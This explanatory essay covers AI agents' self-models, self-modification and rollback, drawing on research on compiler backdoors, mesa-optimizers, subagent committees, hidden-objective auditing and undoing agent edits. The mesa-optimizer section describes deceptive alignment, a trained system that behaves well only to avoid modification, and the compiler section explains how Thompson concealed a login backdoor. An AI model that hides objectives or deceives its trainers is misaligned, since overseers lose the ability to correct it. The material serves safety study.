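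Because the agent never plans beyond its next action, it needs no assumptions about what form it will take later. Its self-model can also catch up after a change, as long as the agent keeps observing the results. But it may take some time to do so. The value of a past step $i$, calculated at step $t$, is

$$v_i = \frac{u_i + \gamma u_{i+1} + \dots + \gamma^{t-i}u_t}{1 - \gamma^{t-i+1}}.$$

The denominator scales up a short record to estimate the value of an endless one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a single step with utility 0.8 gives an estimated value of 8, as if the agent would earn 0.8 forever. A modification that helps at first and does harm later would therefore look good until the harm appeared. The agent would also have little past experience with a completely new kind of modification.

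Hibbard also worries about agents that alter whoever judges them. If people rate each outcome, an agent could get higher ratings by making people easier to please. The altered people would approve of the result, so asking them would not reveal the problem.

His solution is to evaluate the results of each action twice, once with a model of people's values before the action and once with a model of their values after it. If the later values give the same events a higher score, the agent attributes the difference to changing people and gives the action a value of zero. The strictest version of the rule allows no such increase at any later time, while weaker versions use the average or the trend.

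Hibbard also considered judging all actions by people's values at a single date, and having the agent move that date forward as human values develop. But an agent trying to satisfy the values of one date has a reason to remove the part of its program that moves the date forward. It would then keep using an out-of-date standard. His preferred rule avoids this conflict, but it depends on how well the agent's learned model applies to new cases. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the rule will work, and suggests instead estimating the probability that it will.

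### Clean source code and a faulty compiler

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), the programmer Ken Thompson showed that a description can be true in every line and still leave out the part that matters. His example is a compiler, a program that turns human-readable source code into an executable file that a computer can run. Thompson's compiler for the language C was itself written in C, so people used the existing compiler to build each new version.

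Some facts can pass from one version to the next without appearing in the source. Suppose the programmers want the compiler to accept `\v` as the code for a vertical tab, character number 11. They write the number 11 into the source and build a new compiler. They can then replace the number in the source with `\v`, because the new compiler translates `\v` to 11. From then on, the source defines `\v` as `\v`, and only the executable contains the 11.

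Thompson used the same method to hide a fault:

1. He added code that recognized the Unix login program and made it accept a secret password as well as the correct one.
2. He added code that recognized the compiler itself and inserted both pieces of code into the new version. For this he used a self-reproducing program, like a quine with some extra text to carry along.
3. He built the compiler from this altered source and installed it.
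4. He removed both additions from the source.

The source was now clean. But anyone who used the installed compiler to rebuild the compiler from that source got another faulty one.

*Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) repeats the experiment with Thompson's original code, which is only 99 lines plus a 20-line script. On a simulated Unix system, the normal compiler was 10,724 bytes and the faulty one was 12,918. Using the faulty compiler to rebuild the compiler from clean source again produced a 12,918-byte file, and a rebuilt login program accepted the secret password.

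We can think of the source as the compiler's declared self-model. Every line describes something the compiler does, and the source correctly predicts the result for every program except two, login and the compiler itself. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) considers it extremely unlikely that random tests would find such a fault.

Reading the source doesn't reveal the fault either, and Thompson's code interfered with other ways of finding it. Wheeler reports that the demonstration altered the disassembler, a tool for inspecting executable files. The original code also did nothing when someone asked the compiler to display its intermediate text, where the additions would have been visible.

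Thompson arranged for another group at Bell Labs to copy the faulty compiler. *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* reports that the group noticed the compiler growing, although Wheeler writes that nobody ever detected the attack. A bug added an extra byte each time the compiler compiled itself, and the hidden code did not disguise the file's size. The group eventually broke the copying mechanism and ended up with a clean compiler, though Thompson said in 2023 that they never found out what had caused the growth.

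The office assistant could have a similar fault without any attacker. Suppose its update routine tends to drop warnings when it condenses text, including its own instructions for condensing. If the owner restored a perfect set of instructions, the routine would drop the warnings again that night, because the fault is in the routine that processes the instructions.

### Checking with a second compiler

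Wheeler's reply to Thompson is a method called diverse double-compiling, an idea that Henry Spencer first posted in 1998. It uses a second compiler to test whether the suspect one matches its source. Let $A$ be the suspect compiler, $s$ its source and $T$ the second compiler, and write $C(s, X)$ for the result of compiling $s$ with $X$. The test has three steps:

1. Compile the source with the second compiler, to get $B = C(s, T)$.
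2. Compile the same source again with the result, to get $B' = C(s, B)$.
3. Compare $B'$ with $A$, bit by bit.

$A$ and $B$ may look completely different because different compilers produced them. But if $A$ is uncorrupted, both do what $s$ specifies, so both should compile $s$ into the same file. Before the test, Wheeler checks that $A$ reproduces itself when it compiles $s$. A corrupted compiler can pass that check, as Thompson's did.

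Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gives a formal proof that a match shows that the source and the executable correspond, provided that certain assumptions hold. He also demonstrates the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that someone had deliberately corrupted. The main requirements are:

- The second compiler must translate this particular source correctly. It can be slow, and even malicious in other ways, as long as that doesn't affect the result.
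- Compiling the same source must always give the same bits. In the 2023 experiment, two faulty compilers initially differed only because each contained the name of its source file.
- The comparison must take place on a system that the attacker doesn't control.
- Someone must still read the source, because the test shows only that the executable does what the source specifies, which could itself be harmful.

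Wheeler's definition of a match also assumes that the machine running the program works correctly, so it doesn't cover hardware faults. If the files match, either both compilers are clean or both have the same fault, which is unlikely if different people wrote them independently. If they don't match, the cause may be harmless, such as a recorded time or file name.

The Go programming language's developers instead build each new compiler with an earlier release, starting from a version written in C. Anyone can repeat the whole series, and no compiler has to build itself, so a fault could not survive only in the executable.

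Each of these methods, like Hibbard's comparison with people's earlier values, relies on something the suspect part could not change. The owner of the office assistant could do the same by running an independently written update routine on the same notes and comparing the results. But two good summaries of the same notes will usually be worded differently. Wheeler's second compilation removes such differences only because the source specifies exactly what the compiler must produce. No specification determines exactly what a good summary must contain, so someone would have to judge whether the two summaries mean the same thing. A trained policy has a similar problem, because training the same network twice can produce different weights unless the engineers control every random choice and the order of the calculations.

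## What if parts of the agent have objectives of their own?

The office assistant's update routine might drop warnings because it summarizes badly, or because it has an objective that warnings interfere with. Suppose the owner scores the routine by how short it makes the notes. If the routine tries many summaries and keeps the shortest, the warnings will tend to disappear because they take up space. To predict what else will go missing, the owner has to know the routine's objective as well as its task.

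Demski and Garrabrant call the general problem subsystem alignment, which means building an agent whose parts don't work at cross purposes.

### Helpers built for a subgoal

Splitting a task into subgoals may be the only efficient way to solve it. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent that builds houses needs a subagent to handle the stairs. A subagent that cares only about stairs might fill the house with them, so it should care about stairs only as part of a house. But if its goal were to build the whole house, the agent would contain a second house-builder and the problem would be no smaller.

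The subagent therefore gets a simpler target, which it may be able to hit without doing the job. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent with two parts, one that aims for accurate beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, it may find it easier to fool the first part than to do well. They admit that treating the two parts as separate agents is unrealistic, but they conclude from the example that a design should not depend on its parts staying equally powerful.

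They think the problem may be manageable for subagents that people design completely or that the agent sets up explicitly. A self-model can at least list these subagents, although a correction rule that names only the main agent may not cover them. But nobody can design every part of a complex system, so at some point designers have to search for a solution by trial and error, and what they find may itself be an optimizer.

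### Optimizers that training might produce

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) analyses this possibility for trained networks. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through options for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything.

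Training is an optimizer because it searches for network parameters that score well on the base objective, such as a reward. If training finds a network that also runs a search, "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls that network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta") and its objective the mesa-objective. Nobody chooses the mesa-objective directly.

The paper describes a mesa-optimizer as the network itself carrying out the search, and warns against picturing it as a small agent that emerges inside the network. In the office assistant, the mesa-optimizer would be the policy $\pi$. The instruction text could then state one objective while the policy pursued another.

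Hubinger and colleagues give two main reasons why training might favour such networks. The first is variety. Suppose there are $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. Training has $P$ bits of optimization power, and each bit halves the set of policies still in the running. If training tunes the network's responses directly, it has to divide its effort among all $N$ situations. It can instead spend $f(x)$ bits on producing a network that does $x$ bits of searching in whatever situation it meets. The total for each situation is

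$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose $P = 1000$ and $f(x) = 10x$. With 5 situations, the total is $200 - x$, so the best network does no searching. With 50 situations, the total is $20 + 0.8x$, so the best network searches as much as the budget allows.

The second reason is that a search procedure can be a compact way to store a complicated policy. A list of every turn in a long maze takes up more space than a general method for solving mazes. If training favors simple networks, it might therefore produce a network that can solve any maze, even if that network was trained on only one.

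Other factors make training less likely to produce an optimizer. Simple rules are enough for easy tasks such as tic-tac-toe, and a penalty on slow networks favours stored rules over searching. Training also proceeds by small improvements, so it may never reach a search algorithm that is useless until most of it is in place. Hubinger and colleagues call their formula a toy model and wrote in 2019 that systems at the time certainly did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. They also said this would be hard to check, because "optimizer" has no precise general definition and networks are difficult to interpret.

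### Why the objective may be the wrong one

Training selects networks by their behaviour, and different objectives can produce the same behaviour. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The base objective rewards light. A network whose objective is light and a network whose objective is button presses will both press the button as often as they can. The reward arrives with the light rather than the press, so its timing shows which objective is correct. But both networks collect the same reward, so training doesn't favour the correct one. If someone later disconnects the button, the first network will look for another way to turn on the lamp, while the second will keep pressing.

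Training may even favour the wrong objective if that objective is simpler or takes less computation to pursue. Demski and Garrabrant expect mesa-objectives to resemble good rules of thumb, because a network that repeated the original search would not make the problem easier. For example, a search for ways to make pizza might find an optimizer whose objective is to knead dough.

Hubinger and colleagues describe a more worrying possibility, deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer pursues the base objective during training only to avoid modification. They illustrate it with a robot that can go to corner A or corner B in each of five rounds. The base objective rewards A, but the robot's own objective is to reach B as often as possible. Only the first two rounds are training, and if the robot goes to B in either of them, training changes its objective to A. A robot that knows all this will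 go to A twice and then to B three times, because going to B during training would get it there only once.

The paper gives three conditions for deceptive alignment:

- The network's objective must extend past the next change to its parameters.
- The network must have some model of the objective that training selects for.
- It must expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

The second condition seems the easiest to meet, because knowing something about the base objective improves performance in training, and the network may also be able to infer that objective from its inputs. The first is more doubtful. Hubinger and colleagues don't know when training would encourage such long-lasting objectives, but they suggest that it might if good performance required planning across training episodes. The third would require the network to reason out that the threat can end, or to start with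 some expectation of it, because it could hardly discover this by trial and error. They stress that these conditions are possible but not necessarily likely.

### Two parts that look like one

A self-model that lists a single agent with a single objective can fit all of an agent's past behaviour and still be wrong. Suppose the office assistant has found some duplicate files. Option $x$ is to delete them immediately, and option $y$ is to ask first. One part of the assistant favours speed and values $x$ at 10 and $y$ at 6. Another part favours caution and values $x$ at 0 and $y$ at 6. If the first part has weight $w$ and the second has weight $1-w$, the scores are

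$$x: \; 10w + 0(1-w) = 10w, \qquad y: \; 6w + 6(1-w) = 6.$$

The assistant asks first until $w$ passes 0.6.

| Weight on the first part | Score of deleting | Score of asking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 6 | ask |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | ask |
| 0.7 | 7 | 6 | delete |

Suppose that $w$ has always been 0.5, and the declared self-model describes one agent that values deleting at 5 and asking at 6. This model matches every choice the assistant has made between the two. Then the nightly update changes $w$ to 0.7, and the assistant starts deleting. Neither part's values have changed, so comparing them before and after the update would show no difference.

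Offering the assistant more choices would not have revealed the problem. The owner could compare deletion with options of known value and establish that deletion scored exactly 5. But that score could come from a single objective, from two parts with values of 10 and 0 and equal weights, or from two parts with values of 20 and 0 and a weight of 0.25 on the first. The owner would have to change the weight or look inside the assistant to tell these apart.

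*Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) makes a similar point about separate agents. Two agents may behave alike because they follow the same prompt, even though neither influences the other. Agents may also reorganize internally before their behaviour visibly changes. The paper therefore looks for coalitions in the agents' internal states rather than their outputs.

Watching for longer doesn't solve the problem either. Demski and Garrabrant consider programs that should only ever print 1, where a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Some programs print 1 for a long time before they print a 0. To be sure of a program of length $L$ by testing alone, we would have to wait longer than the longest such delay among programs of that length. This maximum is a version of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function. The average delay over all programs of length $L$ also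 grows too fast, because there are only exponentially many programs to divide by. The result doesn't apply to someone who can understand the code, but trained networks are often difficult to understand.

### Committees with a veto

An agent whose parts have different objectives need not act on the sum of their values. In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth considers an agent that works like a committee in which every member has a veto. One member wants pepperoni on the pizza and the other wants mushrooms. The committee will trade plain cheese for either topping, but will then refuse to swap that topping for the other.

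The committee's preferences are incomplete, because it ranks neither topping above the other. This differs from indifference, since an indifferent agent would accept a free swap in either direction. The committee never pays for a series of swaps that returns it to the topping it started with, so its behaviour is consistent, but no single utility function describes it.

Wentworth argues that unanimous committees can represent any consistent preferences. Each member ranks all the options, and the committee prefers one to another only if no member objects. With finitely many options, a finite committee is enough. By this argument, we can describe the agent as a committee, but it doesn't follow that the agent contains such members.

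A committee can also model an agent whose preferences depend on its history. In Wentworth's example, a financial market, the market's total holdings change as traders gain and lose wealth, even if prices return to where they were. The distribution of wealth is a hidden variable, much like $w$ in the assistant. He conjectures that people are similar, and that a complete scan of a human brain would more likely reveal several optimizers negotiating than a single one.

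Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and a co-author argue that such committees tend to merge into a single utility maximizer, because their members can gain by making contracts. The two of them serve as the example:

| Topping | Value to John | Value to David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. Under the proposed contract, each gives up his veto with some probability, and they draw random numbers when they sign to decide whether he does. They choose the two probabilities so that they get anchovy exactly as often as before, and the only overall change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom. If this happens 10% of the time, each gains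 0.1 on average.

Such contracts leave the committee with fewer gaps in its preferences. Wentworth and his co-author conclude that only committees with no profitable contracts left are stable, and that these behave like utility maximizers. For a self-model, the contract is a modification much like a change in $w$, because the committee starts to make different choices even though every member keeps the same values.

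They don't claim a rigorous proof, and they list several weak points. In the basic version, the members ignore the future when they trade but plan ahead when they sign the contract, which could make sense if a designer or a training process arranged the contract beforehand. New information could also change what an option is worth for later trades, so the contract would have to allow for updates. If the members expect different offers, there may be no pair of probabilities that both find attractive, though they might bet on their disagreement instead.

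Another reply is that an agent can have incomplete preferences without having members. It may lack a preference because it lacks information or has not finished a calculation, and then it may have no members to negotiate a contract. The dispute matters for corrigibility because Elliott Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to make the shutdown problem easier. If agents tend to complete their preferences, that safeguard could disappear.

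Even parts that could merge may have reasons not to. Suppose two parts of the assistant each want as much storage as possible, and each values every extra megabyte as much as the last. A merged agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their objectives would give all the storage to the part with the larger weight. With equal weights, it would have no reason to prefer an even split to any other. The two parts might therefore prefer a rule that leaves each in charge of some decisions, even if those decisions sometimes conflict.

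### Parts as probability distributions

*Hierarchical Agency* argues that AI alignment lacks a good mathematical account of agents made of agents. In a good theory, the whole would be the same kind of object as its parts, so the theory would apply at every level. A model in which agents vote and produce a contract doesn't meet this requirement, because a contract is not an agent.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, offer a theory that passes it. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, where a higher probability means that the agent both expects and favours an outcome. To combine agents $P_1, \dots, P_n$ with weights $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_n$ that add up to 1, they multiply:

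$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_1(o)^{\beta_1} \cdots P_n(o)^{\beta_n},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result is another distribution, and therefore another agent. They chose this rule partly because many networks already add up scores in their last layer and convert the total into probabilities, which amounts to the same thing.

A part benefits from joining a combined agent if doing so raises the expected value of $\log P_i$, the part's own measure of how good an outcome is. With only two possible outcomes, two parts with different distributions can never both benefit. The combined probability of the first outcome always lies between theirs, so joining lowers it for one part and raises it for the other. The part with the higher probability gains only if that probability was below one half, and the part with the lower probability gains only if its probability was above one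 half, which can't both be true.

With three outcomes, both can gain. Suppose the parts agree that the assistant should usually ask, but have different second choices:

| Outcome | First part | Second part | Combined, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Delete | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Archive | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

Each part suppresses the other's second choice, which makes their shared favourite more likely. Each part's expected value, by its own measure, rises from about −0.54 to −0.51. But Lee and colleagues prove that an agent can gain from joining a larger group while one of its parts loses.

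Their most important result for self-models is that any agent in this framework can be divided into any number of different subagents. An agent's behaviour therefore doesn't determine its parts. For example, suppose an assistant deletes or asks with equal probability. It might consist of two equally weighted parts, one that would delete 90% of the time and one that would delete 10% of the time, but the figures could also be 80% and 20%. If an update raises the first part's weight to 0.7, the probability of deletion rises to about 71% in the first case and 64% in the second. So two self-models that give the same account of the agent's current behaviour can still disagree about the effect of the same modification.

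Lee and colleagues also study what happens when training strengthens one part but keeps the overall behaviour nearly the same. Suppose the assistant has a careful, a neutral and a careless part, and the careless part opposes asking exactly as strongly as the careful part favours it. With weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the assistant asks half the time. If the careful part's weight rises to 0.4 and the assistant must still ask half the time, the careless part's weight must also rise to 0.4, leaving 0.2 for the neutral part.

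They offer this as an explanation of the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to have a desirable trait can make the opposite trait easier to bring out. But their inequality also allows the extra weight to come from other parts that favour the same trait, in which case the opposing part need not grow. They caution that the "parts" are components of a probability model and need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a real network.

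### Searching for a hidden objective

Researchers can test whether outsiders can detect an unlisted objective by planting one and asking someone to look for it. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models for this purpose, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include excessive deference to the user, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. An AI agent audits a model by questioning it over several turns, using various tools, and then predicts its hidden behaviour. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can measure how much each tool helps.

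They found that a tool can produce accurate hypotheses about the hidden behaviour that the auditing agent fails to use effectively, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. An agent that examined itself with such tools might have the same difficulty, and its self-model could omit an objective for which it already had good evidence. The benchmark tests whether auditors can find behaviours that researchers planted, so it doesn't measure how often training produces hidden objectives by accident.

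## What does rollback restore, and what does it miss?

Even if an incomplete self-model leaves the owner unable to tell which part of the office assistant has gone wrong, the owner could return the whole assistant to a state from before the trouble began. But rollback depends on a description too, because somebody has to decide what to save before a change and know what the change went on to affect.

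### Why some changes need a witness

When an agent raises a timeout from 30 seconds to 60, the new setting doesn't show what the old one was. To see why no clever repair program can get around this, let $m$ be the change, which turns an earlier state $s$ into a later state $m(s)$. Undoing it from the later state alone requires a function $u$ such that

$$u(m(s)) = s$$

for every state the agent might have started in. If the change is "set the timeout to 60", then $m(30) = 60$ and $m(45) = 60$. The function would have to turn 60 into both 30 and 45, so it doesn't exist.

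Other changes have an inverse. Adding 30 seconds to a timeout turns 30 into 60 and 45 into 75, and subtracting 30 restores the original value. But if the software also caps the timeout at 60, both starting values become 60.

A witness $w(s)$, saved before the change, supplies the missing information. It must differ between any two earlier states that lead to the same later state. If $k$ earlier states do so, the witness needs at least $\log_2 k$ bits to distinguish them. A timeout that could have been missing or any whole number from 1 to 300 has 301 possible earlier states, so nine bits are enough.

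Other changes need much larger witnesses. Suppose the assistant's nightly routine condenses 1,000 bits of notes into a 200-bit summary, and the notes could have been any 1,000-bit string. Each summary then corresponds to an average of $2^{800}$ possible sets of notes, so for at least some sets of notes the witness needs 800 bits, about as much information as the summary left out.

Some of the information needed for an undo doesn't exist until the change happens. If an edit opens a network connection, the operating system issues an identifier for it, and the agent needs that identifier to close the connection later. Sah and colleagues therefore give their recovery program three inputs:

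$$\hat{s} = u(m(s),\, w(s),\, R_m(s)),$$

where $R_m(s)$ is a receipt that lists what the change created and $\hat{s}$ is the restored state.

The order of repairs can also matter. Suppose one edit raises a timeout from 30 to 60, and the next doubles it to 120. If the agent undoes the doubling and then restores the saved value of 30, the timeout ends at 30, but if it restores the saved value first and then halves it, the timeout ends at 15.

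### Actions outside the agent

An agent's actions also change things that no backup of the agent contains. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, separate the agent's internal state, which consists of its context and beliefs, from the state of the outside world. They assume that the internal state can always go back, because software can cut the agent's context off at an earlier point. For the outside world, they distinguish four kinds of action:

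| Kind of action | Example | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | reading a file | nothing, because the world hasn't changed |
| Reversible | creating a file | deleting the file |
| Compensable | sending an email | sending a correction |
| Irreversible | settling a payment | no adequate remedy exists |

Suppose the user changes the task while the agent is working, and an earlier action now conflicts with the new instructions. If the action was compensable, somebody has to pay for the remedy. If it was irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the new instructions. Zhai and colleagues point out that a better planner or a more capable model can't reduce these losses, because they come from the actions themselves. Better tools can, for example by letting the agent cancel a booking.

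Whether an action is reversible can also depend on what was there before. Deleting a file undoes its creation only if no file with that name already existed. Setting a timeout to 60 is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, but the first time erases the old value. A list that labels each tool in advance as reversible or irreversible would need to account for such cases.

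Zhai and colleagues also work out how far back an agent should go. Suppose the assistant has taken twelve steps to organize a meeting, including emailing invitations at step 5, and the user then changes the date. The assistant should return to step 4, send a correction, and redo the rest. Returning only to a later step would leave the wrong invitation in place, and going back further would throw away good work. The proof assumes that a longer rollback never carries a smaller penalty, and that only compensable and irreversible actions can stand in the way of the new instructions.

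They tested this rule on simulated planning, travel and publishing tasks. In 1,008 runs with the language model DeepSeek-V3, the results were statistically indistinguishable in quality from those of starting again, but starting again wasted 14.6 times as many steps.

Restoring an agent's internal state can itself cause harm outside the agent. Suppose the assistant pays a bill, and the owner then restores a backup from before the payment. The assistant no longer remembers paying, so it pays again. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes this danger. After a restart, an agent tends to word its request slightly differently, so the outside service treats it as a new one. The restored state may also contain a permission the agent has already used up.

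The reported remedy is to record irreversible actions and their results, then replay those results instead of sending the requests again. This record has to survive the rollback, so a safe restoration doesn't return the assistant to exactly its earlier state. The assistant must keep some knowledge of what it did after that point.

### Testing recovery before accepting a change

Sah and colleagues try to establish, before an agent keeps a change to itself, that the change can be undone. The agent must supply the edit, the witness to save, a recovery program, and an effect contract that lists what the edit will change. Their software, EvoUndo, then makes the edit in many altered versions of the agent's state, runs the recovery program in each, and compares the result with the state before the edit.

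The altered versions matter because a recovery program may work only in the state its author had in mind. For example, a program that always resets the timeout to 30 will pass if the old value was 30 but fail if it was 45 or missing. In the main experiment, a recovery program had to succeed in all ten development states, which the software uses to give feedback. It then had to pass at least 19 of 20 hidden states of a familiar kind and at least 19 of 20 with unfamiliar features, such as deeper folders or a conflicting network connection.

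A language model proposed one edit for each of 600 tasks, and 478 of the edits did what the task required. Recovery failed for 197 of those 478 (41%). An agent that kept every useful edit would therefore have accumulated many changes that it had no working way to undo.

None of the 197 failures involved a simple change to a configuration value, like the timeout. Edits to middleware, a chain of components that handle each request in turn, caused 75 of them. Restoring a chain means restoring both its components and their order.

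The failures had two main causes. The basic recovery language had commands for restoring settings, prompts, tools and the rules for routing requests, but not middleware, files, network connections or event listeners (routines that respond to particular events). Using this language, a program with privileged access to the test states found working recoveries for 48 of the 197 failures. With an extended language that added the missing commands and let it combine repairs in a set order, the program found recoveries for 191.

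These figures count the recoveries the automatic program found, so they don't prove what is possible. The six remaining failures came from flaws in the program, such as looking for a middleware component in the wrong position. Somebody might also find recoveries in the basic language that it missed.

The other cause was poor diagnosis. When the language model tried to repair a failed recovery, it normally learned only which subsystem was affected and what type of defect it had. With detailed feedback, it also learned exactly which values still differed and in what order the edit had changed things. Sah and colleagues tested both kinds of feedback with both languages, and gave the model up to four attempts:

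| Feedback | Recovery language | Repaired, of 48 recoverable in the basic language | Repaired, of 143 recoverable only in the extended one |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | basic | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed | basic | 38 | 0 |
| General | extended | 38 | 142 |
| Detailed | extended | 34 | 133 |

Detailed feedback did not help when the language lacked the necessary command. With the extended language, it made the results slightly worse. A smaller test with a different model, Qwen3.8-27B, did not show this drop, although better feedback and a richer language each still helped. The second test also generated the repairs differently, so it is unclear why the results differed.

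A separate experiment shows that planted faults can be misleading. Sah and colleagues broke the recovery programs of 120 useful edits, for instance by leaving out a witness. With the general type of feedback, the model repaired 114 of these programs but none of the 197 natural failures in the basic language. Of those natural failures, 180 did not fit any category of fault that the researchers had planted.

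Testing in more states also leaves fewer tasks with an acceptable recovery. On 300 new tasks, Sah and colleagues increased the number of development states from two to twenty. False positives, where a recovery passed these tests but failed the hidden ones, fell from 16.8% to none. But the share of tasks for which the system found an acceptable recovery fell from 49.7% to 35.0%, partly because the stricter test rejected programs that would have been reliable enough.

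### What the effect contract can catch

EvoUndo rejects any edit whose contract leaves out an effect that the software observes. To test this check, Sah and colleagues wrote 300 contracts that each left out at least one real effect. The software caught all 300 and raised no false alarms on 300 complete contracts.

This is good evidence that an incomplete declaration can be detected for the parts of the agent that the software models. But the test left out effects that the software could already observe. An edit could also alter a third-party service or a program that EvoUndo doesn't manage, and the comparison would not detect it. Recovery programs can have temporary side effects too, which the check misses if they disappear before the final comparison.

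The office assistant's owner could make the check stricter by comparing more parts of the assistant, but each added part needs its own standard for what counts as restored. A setting is restored when it has its old value. For a file, EvoUndo compares the contents but ignores the time of the last change. If the assistant's behaviour depended on that time, it would act differently in two states that EvoUndo treats as equivalent.

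### Undoing one change but keeping later ones

Restoring a full backup would recover the assistant's memory, text and policy without requiring a detailed list of effects. It would also erase everything the assistant had legitimately learned since the backup. If the owner restored last month's backup to remove one bad rule, the assistant would also forget this month's appointments.

Sah and colleagues compared three methods of undoing an edit while keeping a later one, using 300 tasks. The methods were a full backup, a partial backup containing only the values the earlier edit had changed, and a recovery program written by the language model.

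| Method | Success when the later edit affected a different part | Success when it affected the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Full backup | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Partial backup | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| EvoUndo's recovery program | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

The full backup failed every time because it also removed the later edit. The partial backup did best, and EvoUndo never succeeded where the partial backup failed. Sah and colleagues designed EvoUndo for cases where nobody can simply save and restore the old values, but they haven't shown that it does better there.

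Deciding what to restore is harder when both edits affect the same part. Suppose the routine shortens one of the assistant's notes, and a user then adds a sentence to the shortened version. Restoring the old note would delete the user's sentence. The owner needs a new note that combines the old text with the user's sentence, and neither saved version contains both.

### Summaries, copies and helpers

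A change can also affect other parts of the agent before anyone undoes it. If the assistant saves a false note and later condenses it into a summary, deleting the note leaves the falsehood in the summary. Ding and colleagues list other places where deleted information can survive, including search indexes, stored prompts, shared memories and learned procedures. In one study they review, supposedly forgotten information came back when users asked for it indirectly or under another name.

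Rolling back an agent may leave its helpers, and the work they have done, unchanged. *Quine* (Ke, 2026) describes a system that runs each agent as an ordinary operating-system process. When an agent starts a helper, the helper gets its own copy of certain settings, and later changes to one copy don't affect the other. Suppose the office assistant runs on such a system and starts a helper while the assistant's settings wrongly allow it to delete files without asking. Correcting the assistant's settings won't correct the helper's. Any files the helper writes will also remain after both processes end.

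An operator could trace these effects with a record of which items the agent used to make each new one. Ding and colleagues describe a system that uses such a record to withdraw everything derived from a deleted item, then restores only the parts that pass a check. But the agent has to create the record as it works. If it condenses fifty notes into one summary without recording which notes each sentence came from, nobody can reliably tell later which sentences depended on a deleted note.

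A permanent log that nobody can alter makes an agent's changes easier to trace, but it may also preserve information that a user wants removed. Deleting everything at once can destroy the evidence needed to find copies. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends isolating the suspect material and recording where it went before deleting it.

Even then, recovery reaches only the derived material that someone has found. An operator might correct all ten summaries they found that were based on a false note, yet miss four more in a store they cannot inspect. Chen and colleagues want anyone who claims a recovery to state what they repaired and tested, what they could not reach, and what uncertainty remains.

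They also point out that a recovery is harder to prove than an attack, because one success shows that an attack works, whereas a claim of recovery has to cover every place where the bad material could become active again. Blocking one harmful action isn't enough, because the note that led to it may still be in memory. The repair may also fail later, when the agent starts learning again, and Chen and colleagues found little research that tests for this.

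Rollback of any kind is uncommon in research on such agents. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works by the operations they covered. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 66 with forgetting it, but only 27 offered any form of rollback, all published in 2025 or later. These proportions are rough because Ding and colleagues describe their collection as a map of the field and not a full census.

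The 27 also include methods for very different problems. Some restore a stored fact, while others reverse a half-finished task or try to undo an action in the outside world. Ding and colleagues believe that methods for undoing outside actions are the rarest, although they matter most when an internal repair comes too late. They found no work in their collection that reported how often recovery from corruption succeeded or what resources it required. Sah and colleagues do report success rates, but for undoing an agent's own edits rather than recovering from corrupted memories.

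### When only the self-description goes back

Tallam tested a partial rollback that restored an agent's original self-description but kept its memories. About two thirds of the agent's shift towards quick, decisive answers remained, much as in the invented formula for the office assistant.

The judging model also scored the answers on four other measures. Three of them shifted after the edit, and the share of the shift that remained depends on which score we use:

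| Score | Original | Edited, with memory | Description restored, memory kept | Share of the shift remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive trait | 2.0 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 68% |
| Preference for immediate action | 3.0 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 65% |
| Thoroughness | 7.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 94% |
| Attention to uncertainty | 7.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 94% |

Tallam calculates only the 68% figure. Applying the same formula to the other scores suggests that the restored description made the agent less hasty but recovered almost none of its thoroughness.

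The agent may have later given short, confident answers just because it remembered that the user wanted them. To build up its memories, Tallam sent it messages from a user who asked for the most likely answer, did not want a list of possibilities, and told it to play down uncertainty. One message asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness in the first reply.

We therefore can't tell from the score whether the rollback failed. It failed if the owner wanted the old behaviour back. If the owner wanted only to remove an unauthorized edit and keep the user's preferences, some of the remaining shift was correct. If an agent that had always had the original description also scored 5.4 with the same memories, the edit would have left no lasting effect of its own.

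With only five tasks, the differences between the percentages may be due to chance. But whatever the reason, restoring the description did not bring back the original scores.

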